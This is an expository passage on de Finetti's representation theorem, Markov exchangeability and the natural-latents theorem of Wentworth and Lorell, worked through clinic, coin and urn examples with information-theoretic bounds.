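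Statisticians now call this symmetry *Markov exchangeability*. An agent's beliefs have it if the agent gives the same probability to any two sequences that start in the same state and contain the same number of transitions of each kind. For example, 00110011 and 00010111 both start with 0 and contain two transitions from 0 to 0, two from 0 to 1, one from 1 to 0 and two from 1 to 1. A Markov exchangeable agent must therefore consider them equally probable. It may give a different probability to 01010101, which has the same number of ones but different transition counts.

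The theorem also requires *recurrence*, meaning that the sequence returns to its starting state infinitely often with probability one. A recurrent sequence is a mixture of Markov chains if and only if it is Markov exchangeable. The latent is the transition matrix. According to Fortini and Petrone, this matrix equals the limit of the observed proportions of transitions, much as a coin's hidden bias equals its long-run frequency of heads, and the agent's beliefs about the sequence determine a unique distribution over the matrix.

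A simple example shows why the theorem needs recurrence. Suppose an agent is certain that a device will work for exactly three days and then stay broken forever. If 0 means working and 1 means broken, every possible record is a run of zeros followed by ones. No other sequence has the same transition counts as such a record, so the agent's beliefs are Markov exchangeable. But a Markov chain that leaves state 0 with probability a each day leaves after exactly three days with probability (1 − a)²a, which is at most 4/27, so no mixture of chains can make that outcome certain.

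The proof also relies on recurrence. *Predictive Characterization of Mixtures of Markov Chains* (2014) outlines an argument that cuts the sequence into blocks, each beginning with a visit to the starting state. For example, the sequence 0110010… starts with the blocks 011, 0 and 01. Rearranging whole blocks changes none of the transition counts, so the order of the blocks doesn't matter to the agent. Recurrence guarantees infinitely many blocks, so de Finetti's original theorem applies to them, and they are independent and identically distributed given a latent. A Markov exchangeable sequence whose blocks have this property is a Markov chain.

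In another approach, Fortini and Petrone list, for each state, the states that came immediately after each visit to it. The original sequence is a mixture of recurrent Markov chains exactly when these lists are partially exchangeable, with one group for each state. A two-state chain therefore behaves like the two coins, with the result of each toss deciding which coin is tossed next.

### One record and two agents

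Suppose the clinic notes every morning whether its waiting room is full (1) or not (0), and the first eight entries are 0 1 0 1 0 1 0 1. Alice considers the order of the mornings irrelevant and starts with a uniform distribution over the rate of full mornings. Bob's beliefs are only Markov exchangeable. He has one unknown rate of full mornings after a 1 and another after a 0, and he starts with independent uniform distributions over the two.

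Alice has seen four full mornings out of eight, so her probability that the ninth will be full is (4 + 1)/(8 + 2) = 0.5. Bob uses a similar rule but counts only the transitions out of the current state. If the current state is x, his probability that the next state is y is

(1 + number of steps from x to y) / (2 + number of steps from x).

The eighth morning was full. The three earlier full mornings were all followed by empty ones, so Bob's probability that the ninth is full is (1 + 0)/(2 + 3) = 0.2. If the same eight results had come in another order, Alice's prediction would be the same but Bob's might not:

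| Record so far | Alice's probability of a full morning next | Bob's probability of a full morning next |
|---|---|---|
| 01010101 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| 00001111 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| 00110011 | 0.5 | 0.6 |

Their latents differ too. After the alternating record, Alice has a distribution over a single number, with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.15. Bob has distributions over two numbers. His mean for the rate after an empty morning is 0.83, and his mean for the rate after a full one is 0.2.

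If Bob's two rates of full mornings are a after an empty morning and b after a full one, then Alice's latent, the long-run share of full mornings, is a/(1 + a − b). Alice's latent is therefore a function of Bob's, but Bob's cannot be recovered from Alice's, so the two are not equivalent. For example, the room is full half the time both when a = 0.9 and b = 0.1 and when a = 0.1 and b = 0.9, although the log nearly alternates between full and empty in the first case and has long runs of each in the second.

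Bob's symmetry allows Alice's model, because any exchangeable sequence is also Markov exchangeable. The starting state and the transition counts determine how many ones there are. The transition matrix for Alice's model has two identical rows, but Bob's uniform distributions give zero probability to a and b being exactly equal. Schwarz (2025), in *De Finetti's theorem without symmetries?*, notes this difficulty and concludes that an agent should treat independent tosses as a separate hypothesis. If an agent starts with equal confidence in the two models, the eight alternating entries raise its confidence in Bob's to 0.94, because Alice's model gives them a probability of 1/630 and Bob's gives them 1/40 (taking both values as equally likely for the first morning).

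An agent could also adopt a weaker symmetry than Bob's, but the weaker the symmetry, the more the latent has to contain. If the probabilities depend on the last two mornings, the latent consists of four rates, and if they depend on the last ten, it consists of 1,024.

### The latent as a way of stating a belief

Alice and Bob have seen the same log but hold different latents. De Finetti would have rejected the question of which of them is right about the waiting room, at least in this form. According to Berkovitz's *On de Finetti's instrumentalist philosophy of probability*, de Finetti thought no objective interpretation of probability made sense, and he denied that a person's probabilities are guesses about objective ones. On his view, being unsure about a coin's bias only means having exchangeable beliefs about its tosses. He still found talk of objective probability convenient. In a 1974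 preface, discussed in Bayesian Spectacles' *PROBABILITY DOES NOT EXIST (Part IV)*, he described the usual definitions of it as useless in themselves but valid as auxiliary devices.

Statisticians describe the theorem in ways that suggest different conclusions. The psychologist Eric-Jan Wagenmakers quotes several of them in Bayesian Spectacles' *Struggling with de Finetti's Representation Theorem*. Persi Diaconis and the philosopher Brian Skyrms write that an agent with exchangeable beliefs reasons "just as if" a coin had an unknown chance of heads. José Bernardo writes that observations judged exchangeable "must indeed be a random sample from some model". Wagenmakers doubts that the theorem is as sensational as its admirers think, at least for people who already accept Bayesian methods.

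Bernardo's wording is misleading if readers think the model is something in the world, because the theorem assumes nothing about the world. Alice's beliefs are exchangeable whether or not the room fills up on alternate mornings.

*De Finetti's Gambit* (Schwarz, 2025) nevertheless gives a good argument for de Finetti's position. Scientists learn about chances from frequencies. After h heads and t tails, they multiply their initial confidence in each possible chance θ of heads by θʰ(1 − θ)ᵗ and rescale. If chance is a basic physical quantity, it is hard to explain why this works. Schwarz imagines God creating a world by setting a dial for the chance of heads and then choosing the result of every toss. Every sequence of results is compatible with every setting except 0 and 1, so it is unclear why the results should be evidence about the setting.

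If de Finetti is right, confidence in a value of θ is shorthand for the weight that the mixing measure gives it, not a belief about a separate quantity in the world. The agent's beliefs about outcomes already determine that measure. The rule for updating on frequencies is then a theorem about those beliefs, and needs no further principle to connect chances with outcomes.

Skyrms calls this a *pragmatic reduction* of chance. It identifies which beliefs about outcomes amount to having a belief about chances, without defining the word "chance". Schwarz adds that an agent can then assign probabilities to statements that combine chances and outcomes, such as "the coin is biased towards heads, and at least one of the first three tosses will land heads". The agent multiplies the weight of each possible bias by the probability of the outcomes under that bias. With a uniform mixing measure, this statement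 has probability 31/64. Schwarz compares this to AI research, where it can be useful to add parameters to a space of features and reason in the larger space. The agent can reason freely about the latent, although everything it believes about the latent follows from its beliefs about the observations.

Skyrms also extended the idea to other symmetries. According to the abstract of Skyrms's *Stability and chance*, de Finetti proposed in 1931 that possible chances are degrees of belief conditional on a specification of the chance set-up, and that one should choose the specification with a kind of stability in mind. Skyrms develops this with the *ergodic decomposition*, which splits beliefs with a given symmetry into components that have the same symmetry and cannot be split further. These components serve as the possible chances. Under full exchangeability they are sequences of independent tosses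 with a fixed bias, and under Markov exchangeability with recurrence they are Markov chains.

An agent has *stationary* beliefs if shifting the whole record by a day leaves all its probabilities the same. Suppose an agent is certain that the waiting room is full on alternate mornings, but thinks the room is equally likely to be full or empty on the first morning. These beliefs are stationary, but they do not split into smaller stationary components, because shifting either of the two alternating records by a day turns it into the other. Stationarity therefore yields no uncertain latent, and the "chance" of a full room is one half every morning, even though the agent could infer the rest of the record from a single observation. An agent that treated the two alternating records as separate hypotheses would describe the same beliefs as uncertainty about a latent with two values.

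Herrmann, Levinstein and Mohseni (2025), in *Chance is in the Map, not the Territory*, restate de Finetti's view for readers of the online forum LessWrong. They locate chance in an agent's model of the world and are suspicious of the rival idea that it is a physical "propensity" of things to produce certain outcomes. They also suspect a connection with natural latents, the class of hidden variables for which Wentworth and Lorell give their guarantee, but they don't explore it. If chance is in the model, the connection is not straightforward, because two agents' models could contain different chances unless something made the models alike.

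### Something constant in the world

One possible source of the symmetry is the world itself. Most people who judge that the order of coin tosses is irrelevant do so because they believe the coin is the same each time and its shape does not change. On this realist view, the agent assumes the symmetry because it already believes that something is constant, and de Finetti's theorem recovers that initial belief.

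Lijoi, Prünster and Zhang (2026), in *Ferguson's Dirichlet Process Breakthrough*, trace exchangeability to a principle David Hume discussed in the eighteenth century, the uniformity of nature, which holds that the future will resemble the past. They write that de Finetti turned the symmetry this principle requires between past and future into a condition on probabilities. The condition makes the principle precise, but an agent that adopts it still assumes that the past is a guide to the future.

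The waiting room shows how much can depend on whether the assumed symmetry is correct. Suppose the room keeps alternating for 100 mornings, and an agent's loss is the base-2 logarithm of one over the probability it gave to the whole record. Someone who said "fifty-fifty" every morning would lose 100 bits. Alice loses 103 because she also gives some probability to rates far from one half. Bob loses about 12. Under the symmetry she assumes, Alice cannot learn that the mornings alternate, however long she watches.

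A realist would say that Bob does better because his latent corresponds to something real, perhaps a bus that brings patients to town every second day. A follower of de Finetti can describe the same facts without mentioning anything hidden, by saying that Alice gave a very low probability to what happened and Bob gave it a higher one. Both descriptions are accurate, and the theorem gives no reason to prefer either. But only the realist description gives a reason to expect that a third agent, with no connection to Bob, would also end up with a transition matrix.

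Schwarz illustrates the problem of disagreement with two scientists whose beliefs have radically different symmetries. After the same observations, one writes in a textbook that radium-227 has a half-life of 42 seconds, and the other writes 42 years. De Finetti's account does not make the half-life depend on anyone's wishes, but it is hard not to feel that it does. Bayesians usually reply that people with different priors tend to agree as evidence accumulates, so only a very strange prior would lead a scientist to write 42 years. Schwarz suggests going further and calling such priors irrational, on the view that there is a correct prior or a set of correct ones.

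Berkovitz defends de Finetti differently. Critics often complain that de Finetti's theory allows any beliefs that obey the rules of probability, however crazy. Berkovitz argues that these critics confuse what probabilities are with how people should arrive at them. De Finetti thought probabilities always involve a subjective judgement, but he also required this judgement to be rigorous and to take account of all available information. Schwarz and Berkovitz both add to the theorem a standard for which symmetries an agent should adopt, which gives more reason to expect agreement than the theorem alone does.

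In *Algorithmic Randomness, Exchangeability, and the Principal Principle*, Barrett and Chen (2025) combine exchangeable beliefs with laws of nature that require the world's history to be algorithmically random, which means roughly that no computable test can find a pattern in it. They then derive the Principal Principle, the norm that a rational agent's confidence should match the objective chance when the agent knows it. If such a law governed the waiting room, it would rule out the alternating log, and the symmetry Alice assumes would fit her world.

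### Patterns that a symmetric agent cannot expect

Alice's trouble with the alternating log points to an objection to exchangeability itself. Schwarz considers twenty tosses that have gone HTHTHTHTHTHTHTHTHTHT. Most people would bet on heads next, because the tosses may well go on alternating. After THHTHTHHTTTHHTTHTHHT, which also has ten heads and ten tails, heads and tails seem equally likely. An agent with exchangeable beliefs must give the two sequences the same probability, and must do the same when a head is added to the end of each. So it must give the next toss the same probability of heads in both cases. Schwarz concludes that a rational agent's beliefs are not exchangeable.

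A Markov exchangeable agent can learn the pattern in this example, because strict alternation is a Markov chain. It cannot learn every pattern on Schwarz's list, such as HHTHHTHHT…. The sequences HHTHHT and HHHTHT start in the same state and have the same transition counts, so the agent must give them the same probability, although only the first follows the pattern. An agent that remembers the last two tosses can learn this pattern but will miss some longer ones.

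An agent that gives some weight to every simple pattern would assume hardly any symmetry. Schwarz cites Ray Solomonoff's universal prior, which favours sequences that a short computer program could produce, as an attractive candidate for ideal initial beliefs. This prior almost never gives two finite sequences of the same length the same probability, so it is not exchangeable and de Finetti's theorem does not apply.

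Schwarz offers a repair for an agent that is unsure whether the sequence follows one of a finite list D of deterministic patterns or comes from tosses with an unknown bias. The agent's overall beliefs have no interesting symmetry, but its beliefs conditional on no pattern in D holding are a mixture of independent tosses. Ruling out the patterns doesn't change this mixture, because independent tosses would produce any particular infinite sequence in D with probability zero.

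For example, suppose an agent initially gives probability 0.01 to strict alternation beginning with an empty morning, and 0.99 to Alice's model. After the eight alternating entries, it gives the pattern probability 0.86 and an empty ninth morning probability 0.93. If the ninth morning is full, the pattern's probability falls to zero and the agent makes the same predictions as Alice from then on. The agent's latent consists of whether there is a pattern and, if there is none, the rate of full mornings.

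The repair preserves the de Finetti latent, but the agent needs a list of patterns. A second agent with a different list would make different predictions and have a different latent. Schwarz suspects that one could drop the restriction to finitely many patterns, but does not show how.

A different reply appeals to the limits of real reasoners. Fifty coin tosses have more than a quadrillion possible results, and an agent could not store a separate probability for each or revise them all after every toss. Schwarz points out that an agent with a beta distribution over the bias needs to store only two numbers and can update by adding 1 to one of them. Solomonoff's prior, by contrast, cannot be computed. A limited mind may therefore almost inevitably assume substantial symmetries, whether or not an ideal one would.

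Schwarz conjectures that human brains store their expectations in something like this form. If so, people seem to have beliefs about chances because their brains represent them, and de Finetti's theorem isn't needed to explain where those beliefs come from. He proposes this as an interpretation of human reasoning and reports no experiment that tests it. The argument from limited memory is also less specific than the conjecture. It gives every limited agent a reason to adopt some symmetry, but an agent with more memory could adopt a weaker one, and Bob's four transition counts take little more memory than Alice's two totals.

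### What counts as the same kind of observation

Exchangeability also depends on what the agent knows. Suppose eight of the first ten children at the clinic have a fever, as do two of the first ten adults. An agent that sees only the fever column, and starts with a uniform distribution over the rate, gives the next patient a probability of fever of 11/22, or 0.5. An agent that also knows the patients' ages may treat them as two groups. With independent uniform distributions for each group, it gives the next child a probability of 0.75 and the next adult 0.25. The first agent made no mistake, since order was irrelevant given what it knew, but the symmetry it assumed would no longer hold if it learned the patients' ages.

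Fortini and Petrone give a similar example from clinical trials. If several hospitals give their patients the same treatment, a statistician may judge that the hospitals' names carry no information. If each hospital gives a different dose, the names matter, and the statistician will expect similar results from hospitals with similar doses. De Finetti could accept this, because for him exchangeability expressed an agent's information. But it follows that two reasonable agents can posit different latents just because one of them knows more.

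Knowing more about the data is not always a reason to divide it further. De Finetti observed that an agent may distinguish any number of types, such as tosses of the same coin by different people or at different temperatures. If the types vary continuously, as temperature does, nearly every new toss belongs to a type the agent has never seen, so the agent has only indirect evidence about it. To learn anything, the agent has to treat some different cases as similar. Exchangeability does not determine which cases to treat as similar, because an agent has to sort its observations into kinds before it can ask whether their order matters.

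Suppose the town holds a market on every even-numbered day. Carol, a third agent, records a 1 each morning that the waiting room *fits the calendar*, meaning that it is full on a market day or empty on any other day, and a 0 otherwise. All eight mornings in the alternating log fit, so she records eight 1s. Like Alice, she considers the order of her entries irrelevant and starts with a uniform distribution over the rate of 1s. Her probability that the ninth morning will fit is (8 + 1)/(8 + 2) = 0.9. The ninth is not a market day, so her probability of a full room is 0.1, while Alice's is 0.5.

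Alice and Carol use the same theorem, initial distribution and formula, and differ only in what they count as the same result on different days. An agent could have both symmetries only if it were certain that the rate of full mornings is one half, and it would then never learn anything from the log. To see this, let p be that rate. The probability that two market mornings both fit is the average of p², for two other mornings it is the average of (1 − p)², and for one of each it is the average of p(1 − p). If the order of Carol's entries is irrelevant, these three averages are equal, so the average of p² + (1 − p)² − 2p(1 − p) is zero. That expression equals (2p − 1)², which is never negative, so its average is zero only if p is certain to be one half.

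Philosophers know this problem from Nelson Goodman's invented word "grue", which applies to things examined before a certain date if they are green, and to all other things if they are blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. An agent that treats grueness as the property to count will expect emeralds examined after that date to be blue.

Skyrms's emphasis on stability suggests a partial answer, since an agent can prefer to sort its observations in the way that gives it stable probabilities. Evidence can help it choose, because Carol's model gave the eight mornings a probability of 1/9, compared with 1/40 for Bob's and 1/630 for Alice's. An agent that began with equal confidence in all three models would now give Carol's a probability of 0.81, Bob's 0.18 and Alice's about 0.01. But an agent could make this comparison only if it already had Carol's category.

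Whoever made the clinic's table already chose how to divide the data, by giving each patient a row and fever a column. Two agents that receive the table therefore start with the same kinds of observation. A child who learns from sights and sounds and a neural network that learns from text share no such table, so any tendency to divide their data in similar ways must come from something other than exchangeability.

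## When agreement on predictions forces equivalent latents

Suppose two agents do share a table and make the same predictions about it. In September 2025, Wentworth and Lorell published a theorem on when one agent's latent must then be a function of the other's. The theorem concerns two observables, X₁ and X₂. Each can be a single entry or a large body of data, such as a year of patient records, as long as the agents agree on which data belong to X₁ and which to X₂.

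The theorem assumes *agreement on observables*, which means that Alice's and Bob's models give every combination of values of X₁ and X₂ the same probability. It also assumes *mediation* in both models. Given the agent's latent, X₁ and X₂ are independent:

P(x₁, x₂ | λ) = P(x₁ | λ) × P(x₂ | λ) for every value λ of the latent.

A latent with this property is a *mediator*, and it accounts for all the dependence between X₁ and X₂. The independence only has to hold in the agent's own model, so mediation, like exchangeability, is a condition on beliefs.

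Tying one agent's latent to the other's requires *redundancy* as well as mediation. A latent is redundant if X₁ and X₂ each determine it on their own. Wentworth and Lorell give the example of a bicycle's colour, which one can work out from any of several small patches of a photograph. A *natural latent* is a mediator that is also redundant. The temperature of a gas at equilibrium is approximately a natural latent, because any sizeable chunk of the gas gives almost the same temperature, and the detailed states of two distant chunks are almost independent given the temperature.

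In the clinic, the season mediates between the fevers of two patients, but it is far from redundant, because one patient's fever reduces uncertainty about the season only from 1 bit to about 0.72 bits. The fever records of ten patients reduce it to 0.065 bits, so the season is close to a natural latent if X₁ is one group of ten patients and X₂ is another. Wentworth and Lorell recommend this kind of grouping for a die rolled 1,000 times, with the first 500 rolls as one observable and the last 500 as the other, because their error bound gets worse as the number of observables grows.

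### A mediator determines every redundant latent

The central result is that if M is a mediator between X₁ and X₂, and R is redundant over them, then R is a function of M. *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents*, an earlier essay on the same mathematics, compares the mediator to a pipe between X₁ and X₂. Information can travel between them only through the pipe, so any information present at both ends must have passed through it.

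A short argument proves the exact case. Let A be any event concerning R, such as "R equals 3". Since X₁ determines R, A happens exactly when X₁ falls in some set S₁. Since X₂ also determines R, A happens exactly when X₂ falls in some set S₂. Given M, the two observables are independent, so

P(A | M) = P(X₁ ∈ S₁ and X₂ ∈ S₂ | M) = P(X₁ ∈ S₁ | M) × P(X₂ ∈ S₂ | M) = P(A | M)².

Only 0 and 1 equal their own squares. Therefore, once M is known, every event concerning R is either certain or impossible, which means that M determines R.

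Real latents rarely meet these conditions exactly, so the theorem also has an approximate form. It needs one more quantity from information theory. The *mutual information* I(X; Y) is H(Y) − H(Y | X), the number of bits that X reveals about Y on average, and I(X; Y | M) is the same quantity when M is already known. The mediation error ε_med is a bound on I(X₁; X₂ | M), which equals the KL divergence that Wentworth and Lorell use. The redundancy error ε_red is a bound on both H(R | X₁) and H(R | X₂). The theorem then gives

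H(R | M) ≤ ε_med + 2ε_red.

Wentworth and Lorell prove this with diagrams that show which variables depend directly on which. Their main tool is the Dangly Bit Lemma. If X determines Y to within ε bits, then adding a copy of Y to any diagram containing X, attached to X alone, increases the diagram's error by at most ε. The added error is the information the other variables give about Y once X is known, which cannot exceed the uncertainty about Y that remains given X.

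The proof starts from the diagram in which X₁ and X₂ each depend only on M, with error ε_med. It attaches one copy of R to X₁ and another to X₂, each adding at most ε_red to the error, and then drops X₁ and X₂. The two copies of R are now linked only through M, so R is independent of itself given M to within ε_med + 2ε_red bits. The mutual information between R and itself given M is H(R | M), which is zero only if R is constant given M.

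The rules of entropy lead to the same bound:

H(R | M) = I(R; X₁ | M) + H(R | M, X₁)
≤ I(X₂, R; X₁ | M) + H(R | X₁)
= I(X₂; X₁ | M) + I(R; X₁ | M, X₂) + H(R | X₁)
≤ ε_med + H(R | X₂) + H(R | X₁).

Neither agent's model specifies a joint distribution over both latents. Exact redundancy removes this difficulty. If Alice's latent is a function of X₁, then Bob's model, which already relates X₁ to his own latent, also determines how her latent relates to his. In the approximate case, the bound holds for every joint distribution compatible with the two models.

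This explains why Alice's and Bob's random draws of a patient's infection status could differ. Infection mediates exactly between fever and cough, but either symptom alone leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty about it. Under the theorem, Alice's value can therefore leave up to 0.94 bits of uncertainty about Bob's. The actual uncertainty was about half a bit.

### The smallest mediator and the largest redundant latent

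Suppose Alice's latent is natural. Every mediator determines it because it is redundant, and in this sense it is the smallest mediator. It is also a mediator, so it determines every redundant latent and is the largest redundant latent. For the gas, any variable that makes two distant chunks independent must determine the temperature. Anything one could learn from either chunk alone, such as whether water would freeze at that temperature, is a function of the temperature.

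If Bob's latent is natural too, each latent determines the other, so the two are equivalent. If both are only approximately natural, each leaves at most ε_med + 2ε_red bits of uncertainty about the other.

*Why Care About Natural Latents?* applies this to the case of Alice's die and Bob's neural network. Suppose a researcher finds activations in the network that pass two tests. First, two batches of rolls are approximately independent given the activations. Second, the researcher can estimate the activations to reasonable precision from either batch. Those activations are approximately equivalent to what Alice calls the bias of the die. If they pass only the second test, they may contain less information than the bias, such as just the rate at which the die lands on 1 or 2. The researcher can therefore check for a match without knowing how the network was trained or what its other parts do.

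Bob can also stand for a scientific theory that nobody has thought of yet. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that a scientist who works with natural latents can expect them to carry over to a new theory if the old theory predicted the two observables correctly and the new theory's latents explain all the interaction between them.

They also expect many kinds of systems to end up using natural latents. A system that predicts X₂ from X₁ through a narrow channel has a reason to keep only the smallest mediator, and a system that must work when some of its inputs fail has a reason to track what is redundant. The theorem doesn't prove either claim, because it relates latents that the agents already have and doesn't cover how they came to have them.

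### Why nothing weaker will do

Wentworth and Lorell also prove a converse for the case where Alice knows only that Bob's latent is a mediator. If her latent is also a mediator, and is guaranteed to be a function of Bob's latent whichever mediator he uses, then her latent must be natural.

The proof uses two odd latents that the assumptions allow Bob to choose. The first is X₁ itself. Once he knows X₁, he can learn nothing more about it from X₂, so X₁ trivially mediates between the two. Alice's latent must then be a function of X₁. Bob could also have chosen X₂, so her latent must be a function of X₂ as well and is therefore redundant.

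This argument does not show that Alice's latent mediates, so the theorem has to assume it. Without this assumption, her latent could be a constant, which is a function of every latent Bob could have but explains nothing about the link between X₁ and X₂.

Wentworth and Lorell state the converse only for the case with no further constraints on Bob, which allows him to use raw data as his latent. One could object that such a Bob is unrealistic, because an agent like that would be a poor candidate for having concepts at all. If we knew more about how Bob forms his latents, a weaker condition on Alice's might be enough.

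But two agents with more sensible latents can also fail to match. In the earlier example of clinics in neighbouring towns, the two towns' seasons agree with probability 0.9. Suppose X₁ is an endless record of fevers at the first clinic and X₂ is the same for the second. Alice's latent is the season in the first town, and Bob's is the season in the second. The two records are independent given either latent, and the agents agree on every prediction. Yet Alice's latent leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty about Bob's. Neither latent is redundant, because neither town's record determines the other town's season.

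### When an exact natural latent exists

A redundant latent requires some function of X₁ to equal some function of X₂ with certainty. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that an exact natural latent exists if and only if X₁ and X₂ are independent given the common value of two such functions.

For example, suppose each patient's file states the season as well as whether the patient has a fever. The joint probabilities for two files from the same season are:

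| | Mild, fever | Mild, no fever | Bad, fever | Bad, no fever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild, fever | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0 | 0 |
| Mild, no fever | 0.08 | 0.32 | 0 | 0 |
| Bad, fever | 0 | 0 | 0.32 | 0.08 |
| Bad, no fever | 0 | 0 | 0.08 | 0.02 |

The possible combinations form two blocks, and within each block the files are independent. The season identifies the block, so it is an exact natural latent.

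The zero-probability pairs are essential. If every value of X₁ could occur with every value of X₂, a function of X₁ could always equal a function of X₂ only if both were constant, and a constant mediates only between independent observables. So if a clerk independently enters the wrong season in one file in a thousand, there is no longer an exact natural latent. The true season is still a very good approximate one, because it mediates exactly and either file alone leaves at most about 0.011 bits of uncertainty about it.

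Information theorists have studied the same two conditions since the 1970s, when they proposed two measures of the information that a pair of variables has in common. Gács and Körner's measure is the entropy of the largest exactly redundant latent. Wyner's is the smallest amount of information about the pair that any mediator can contain. The mutual information lies between them, and all three are equal when an exact natural latent exists, as with the files before the clerk's errors, where each is 1 bit. *Tension Bounds for Information Complexity* (Prabhakaran and Prabhakaran, 2014) uses *tension*, the part of a correlation that no common variable can capture, to derive lower bounds on how much two parties must communicate to compute something together.

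### The two halves of an exchangeable sequence

The link between natural latents and de Finetti's theorem takes only a few steps to derive. Let X₁, X₂, X₃, … now be the terms of an infinite exchangeable sequence on a standard Borel space. Put the odd-numbered terms in one observable and the even-numbered terms in another:

O = (X₁, X₃, X₅, …) and E = (X₂, X₄, X₆, …).

All the terms are independent given the de Finetti latent Q, so the halves O and E are also independent given Q. This makes Q an exact mediator between them.

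Q is also exactly redundant, because either the odd terms or the even terms alone determine it. The long-run frequencies in each half equal Q with probability one.

The de Finetti latent is therefore an exact natural latent over the two halves. Any latent that makes the halves independent determines it, and any quantity that each half alone determines is a function of it. The proof by squaring covers this case even when Q has a continuous range of values and infinite entropy, because it uses only the probabilities of events. Any division of the sequence into two infinite parts, not only into odd and even terms, gives the same Q.

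Because the mixing measure is unique, two agents with the same predictions have the same probability distribution over the de Finetti latent, but this is only agreement in law. The natural latent theorem shows that if Bob's latent separates the halves, it determines the value of Alice's de Finetti latent in each run. Bob's latent may contain other information, such as the colour of the clinic's front door. If Bob's latent is also redundant, the two latents are equivalent.

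Bob's latent may not meet the condition. Suppose he models the sequence as draws from a Pólya urn that starts with one red ball and one black one, and his only hidden variable is the urn's starting contents. These are fixed, so knowing them does not make the two halves of the sequence independent, and the theorem does not apply. It does apply to the limiting proportion of red balls, but an agent can assign the correct probability to every draw without representing that limit.

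The same derivation works for Markov exchangeability, one of the weaker symmetries, when the sequence is recurrent. If we cut the sequence into blocks at each visit to its starting state, as before, and assign the blocks alternately to two halves, the transition matrix is an exact natural latent over the halves. This result does not help reconcile Alice and Bob at the waiting room, though, because they made different predictions.

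### Two batches of a thousand flips

No agent sees half of an infinite sequence. Wentworth and Lorell work out a finite example in which someone flips a coin 1,000 times (X₁) and then another 1,000 times (X₂), with a uniform prior over the coin's unknown bias. The redundant latent is the median of X₁, which records only whether heads or tails came up more often.

The bias mediates exactly between the batches, so ε_med is zero. The first batch determines its own median, but the second determines it only approximately, because the two majorities can differ if the coin is nearly fair. Averaged over all possible results, the second batch leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first batch's median. The theorem then implies that the bias leaves at most 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12, bits of uncertainty about that median.

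Most of this uncertainty comes from coins with a bias close to one half. A batch of 1,000 flips determines the bias to within roughly 0.03 either way, and a uniform distribution puts about 6% of its weight within 0.03 of one half. In those cases the median is nearly as uncertain as a fair coin toss, which has 1 bit of uncertainty, so the overall uncertainty is about 0.06 bits.

Keeping the two errors separate tightens the bound from 0.12 to 0.058 bits, because the first batch contributes no redundancy error. Wentworth and Lorell leave this improvement as an exercise. The actual uncertainty about the median given the bias is about 0.041 bits.

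Bob's urn gives the same predictions as this coin, so we can test the theorem on it too. After 1,000 draws, the urn's contents mediate between the first batch and the second, because later draws depend on earlier ones only through the contents. By the theorem, the contents must determine the median of the second batch to within 0.058 bits. They leave exactly that much uncertainty, so the tighter bound cannot be improved in general. Bob therefore has a counterpart of this redundant latent, though his model doesn't include a coin's bias.

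The median itself is not a natural latent, because the two batches share about 3.9 bits of mutual information and about 2.9 of these remain once the median is known. A coin that gives mostly heads may do so 55% or 95% of the time, and either batch provides strong evidence about which.

### The bias as an approximate natural latent

The bias mediates better than the median but fails redundancy. It is a real number with infinitely many digits, and a finite batch cannot determine them all, so H(bias | X₁) is infinite.

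A weaker condition, which Wentworth and Lorell used in earlier work, requires only that the second batch add little information about the latent beyond what the first batch gave. It allows each agent's latent to contain its own random noise, so it does not make latents equivalent by itself. The bias fails this condition too, by an amount that does not shrink as the batches grow. According to a formula in *Rate-Distortion Bounds on Bayes Risk in Supervised Learning* (2016), based on work by Clarke and Barron, n observations from a smooth family of distributions with t parameters convey (t/2) log₂ n bits about those parameters, plus a constant. For the coin, t is 1 and the constant is about −0.60 if the prior is uniform, so 1,000 flips convey 4.38 bits about the bias and 2,000 flips convey 4.88, half a bit more.

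Doubling n always adds t/2 bits. A second batch of flips as long as the first therefore adds roughly half a bit of information about the coin's bias, whether each batch has a thousand flips or a billion. For a six-sided die, which has five free parameters, a second batch of rolls adds about 2.5 bits.

*(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* avoids the infinite digits by using a die's bias "to reasonable precision" as the natural latent. For the coin, one can divide the range of possible biases into intervals and let the latent be the interval that contains the bias. If the intervals are wide, the latent is easy to determine from one batch, but the batches still share information about where in the interval the bias lies. Narrowing the intervals enough makes the batches nearly independent given the latent, but then one batch often isn't enough to tell which interval is correct.

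The trade-off depends on the width of the intervals relative to the standard error, which is the typical gap between the bias and the frequency of heads in one batch. For 1,000 flips of a nearly fair coin, the standard error is about 0.016. For long batches, the normal approximation gives these errors in bits:

| Interval width, in standard errors | Redundancy error | Mediation error | ε_med + 2ε_red |
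|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.10 | 0.004 | 4.21 |
| 2 | 1.25 | 0.05 | 2.56 |
| 4 | 0.65 | 0.29 | 1.60 |
| 8 | 0.33 | 0.87 | 1.53 |
| 16 | 0.16 | 1.66 | 1.99 |

The theorem's bound is best, at 1.47 bits, when the intervals are about six standard errors wide. Longer batches shrink both the standard error and the best interval width, but they don't change the errors in the table.

For batches of any fixed length, no exact natural latent exists, because any number of heads in the first batch can occur with any number in the second. Prabhakaran and Prabhakaran report that the set of mediation and redundancy errors that latents can achieve for a given pair of variables is closed. This means that if latents could bring all the errors arbitrarily close to zero, some latent would reach zero. Since no latent does, the errors cannot all be made arbitrarily small. Their redundancy errors are of the weaker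 kind, so the conclusion holds for both versions of the condition.

For a smooth prior such as the uniform one, that lower limit does not fall towards zero as the batches get longer. Suppose some latent had both errors close to zero. By redundancy, the latent would add almost nothing to a prediction of the second batch made from the first. By mediation, the first batch would add almost nothing to a prediction of the second made from the latent. All the first-batch frequencies that go with one value of the latent would therefore give nearly the same prediction for the second batch, so they would lie within a small fraction of a standard error of each other. But the second batch must also nearly determine the latent. Given the second batch, the first-batch frequency still varies by more than a standard error, and nearly all of those possible frequencies would have to go with the same value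 of the latent. These two requirements contradict each other at every batch length.

This is consistent with the result for infinite halves, where both errors are exactly zero because each half determines every binary digit of the bias. Finite batches determine only the leading digits, about one more each time the batches become four times as long. At any finite length, there are some digits at the limit of precision that one batch indicates and the other does not confirm.

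The errors matter less for larger batches, because they stay constant while the amount of information in the latent grows. With intervals of six standard errors, the rounded bias contains about 3.8 bits for batches of 1,000 flips and 8.8 bits for batches of a million. The bound of 1.47 bits is about 39% of the first figure and 17% of the second.

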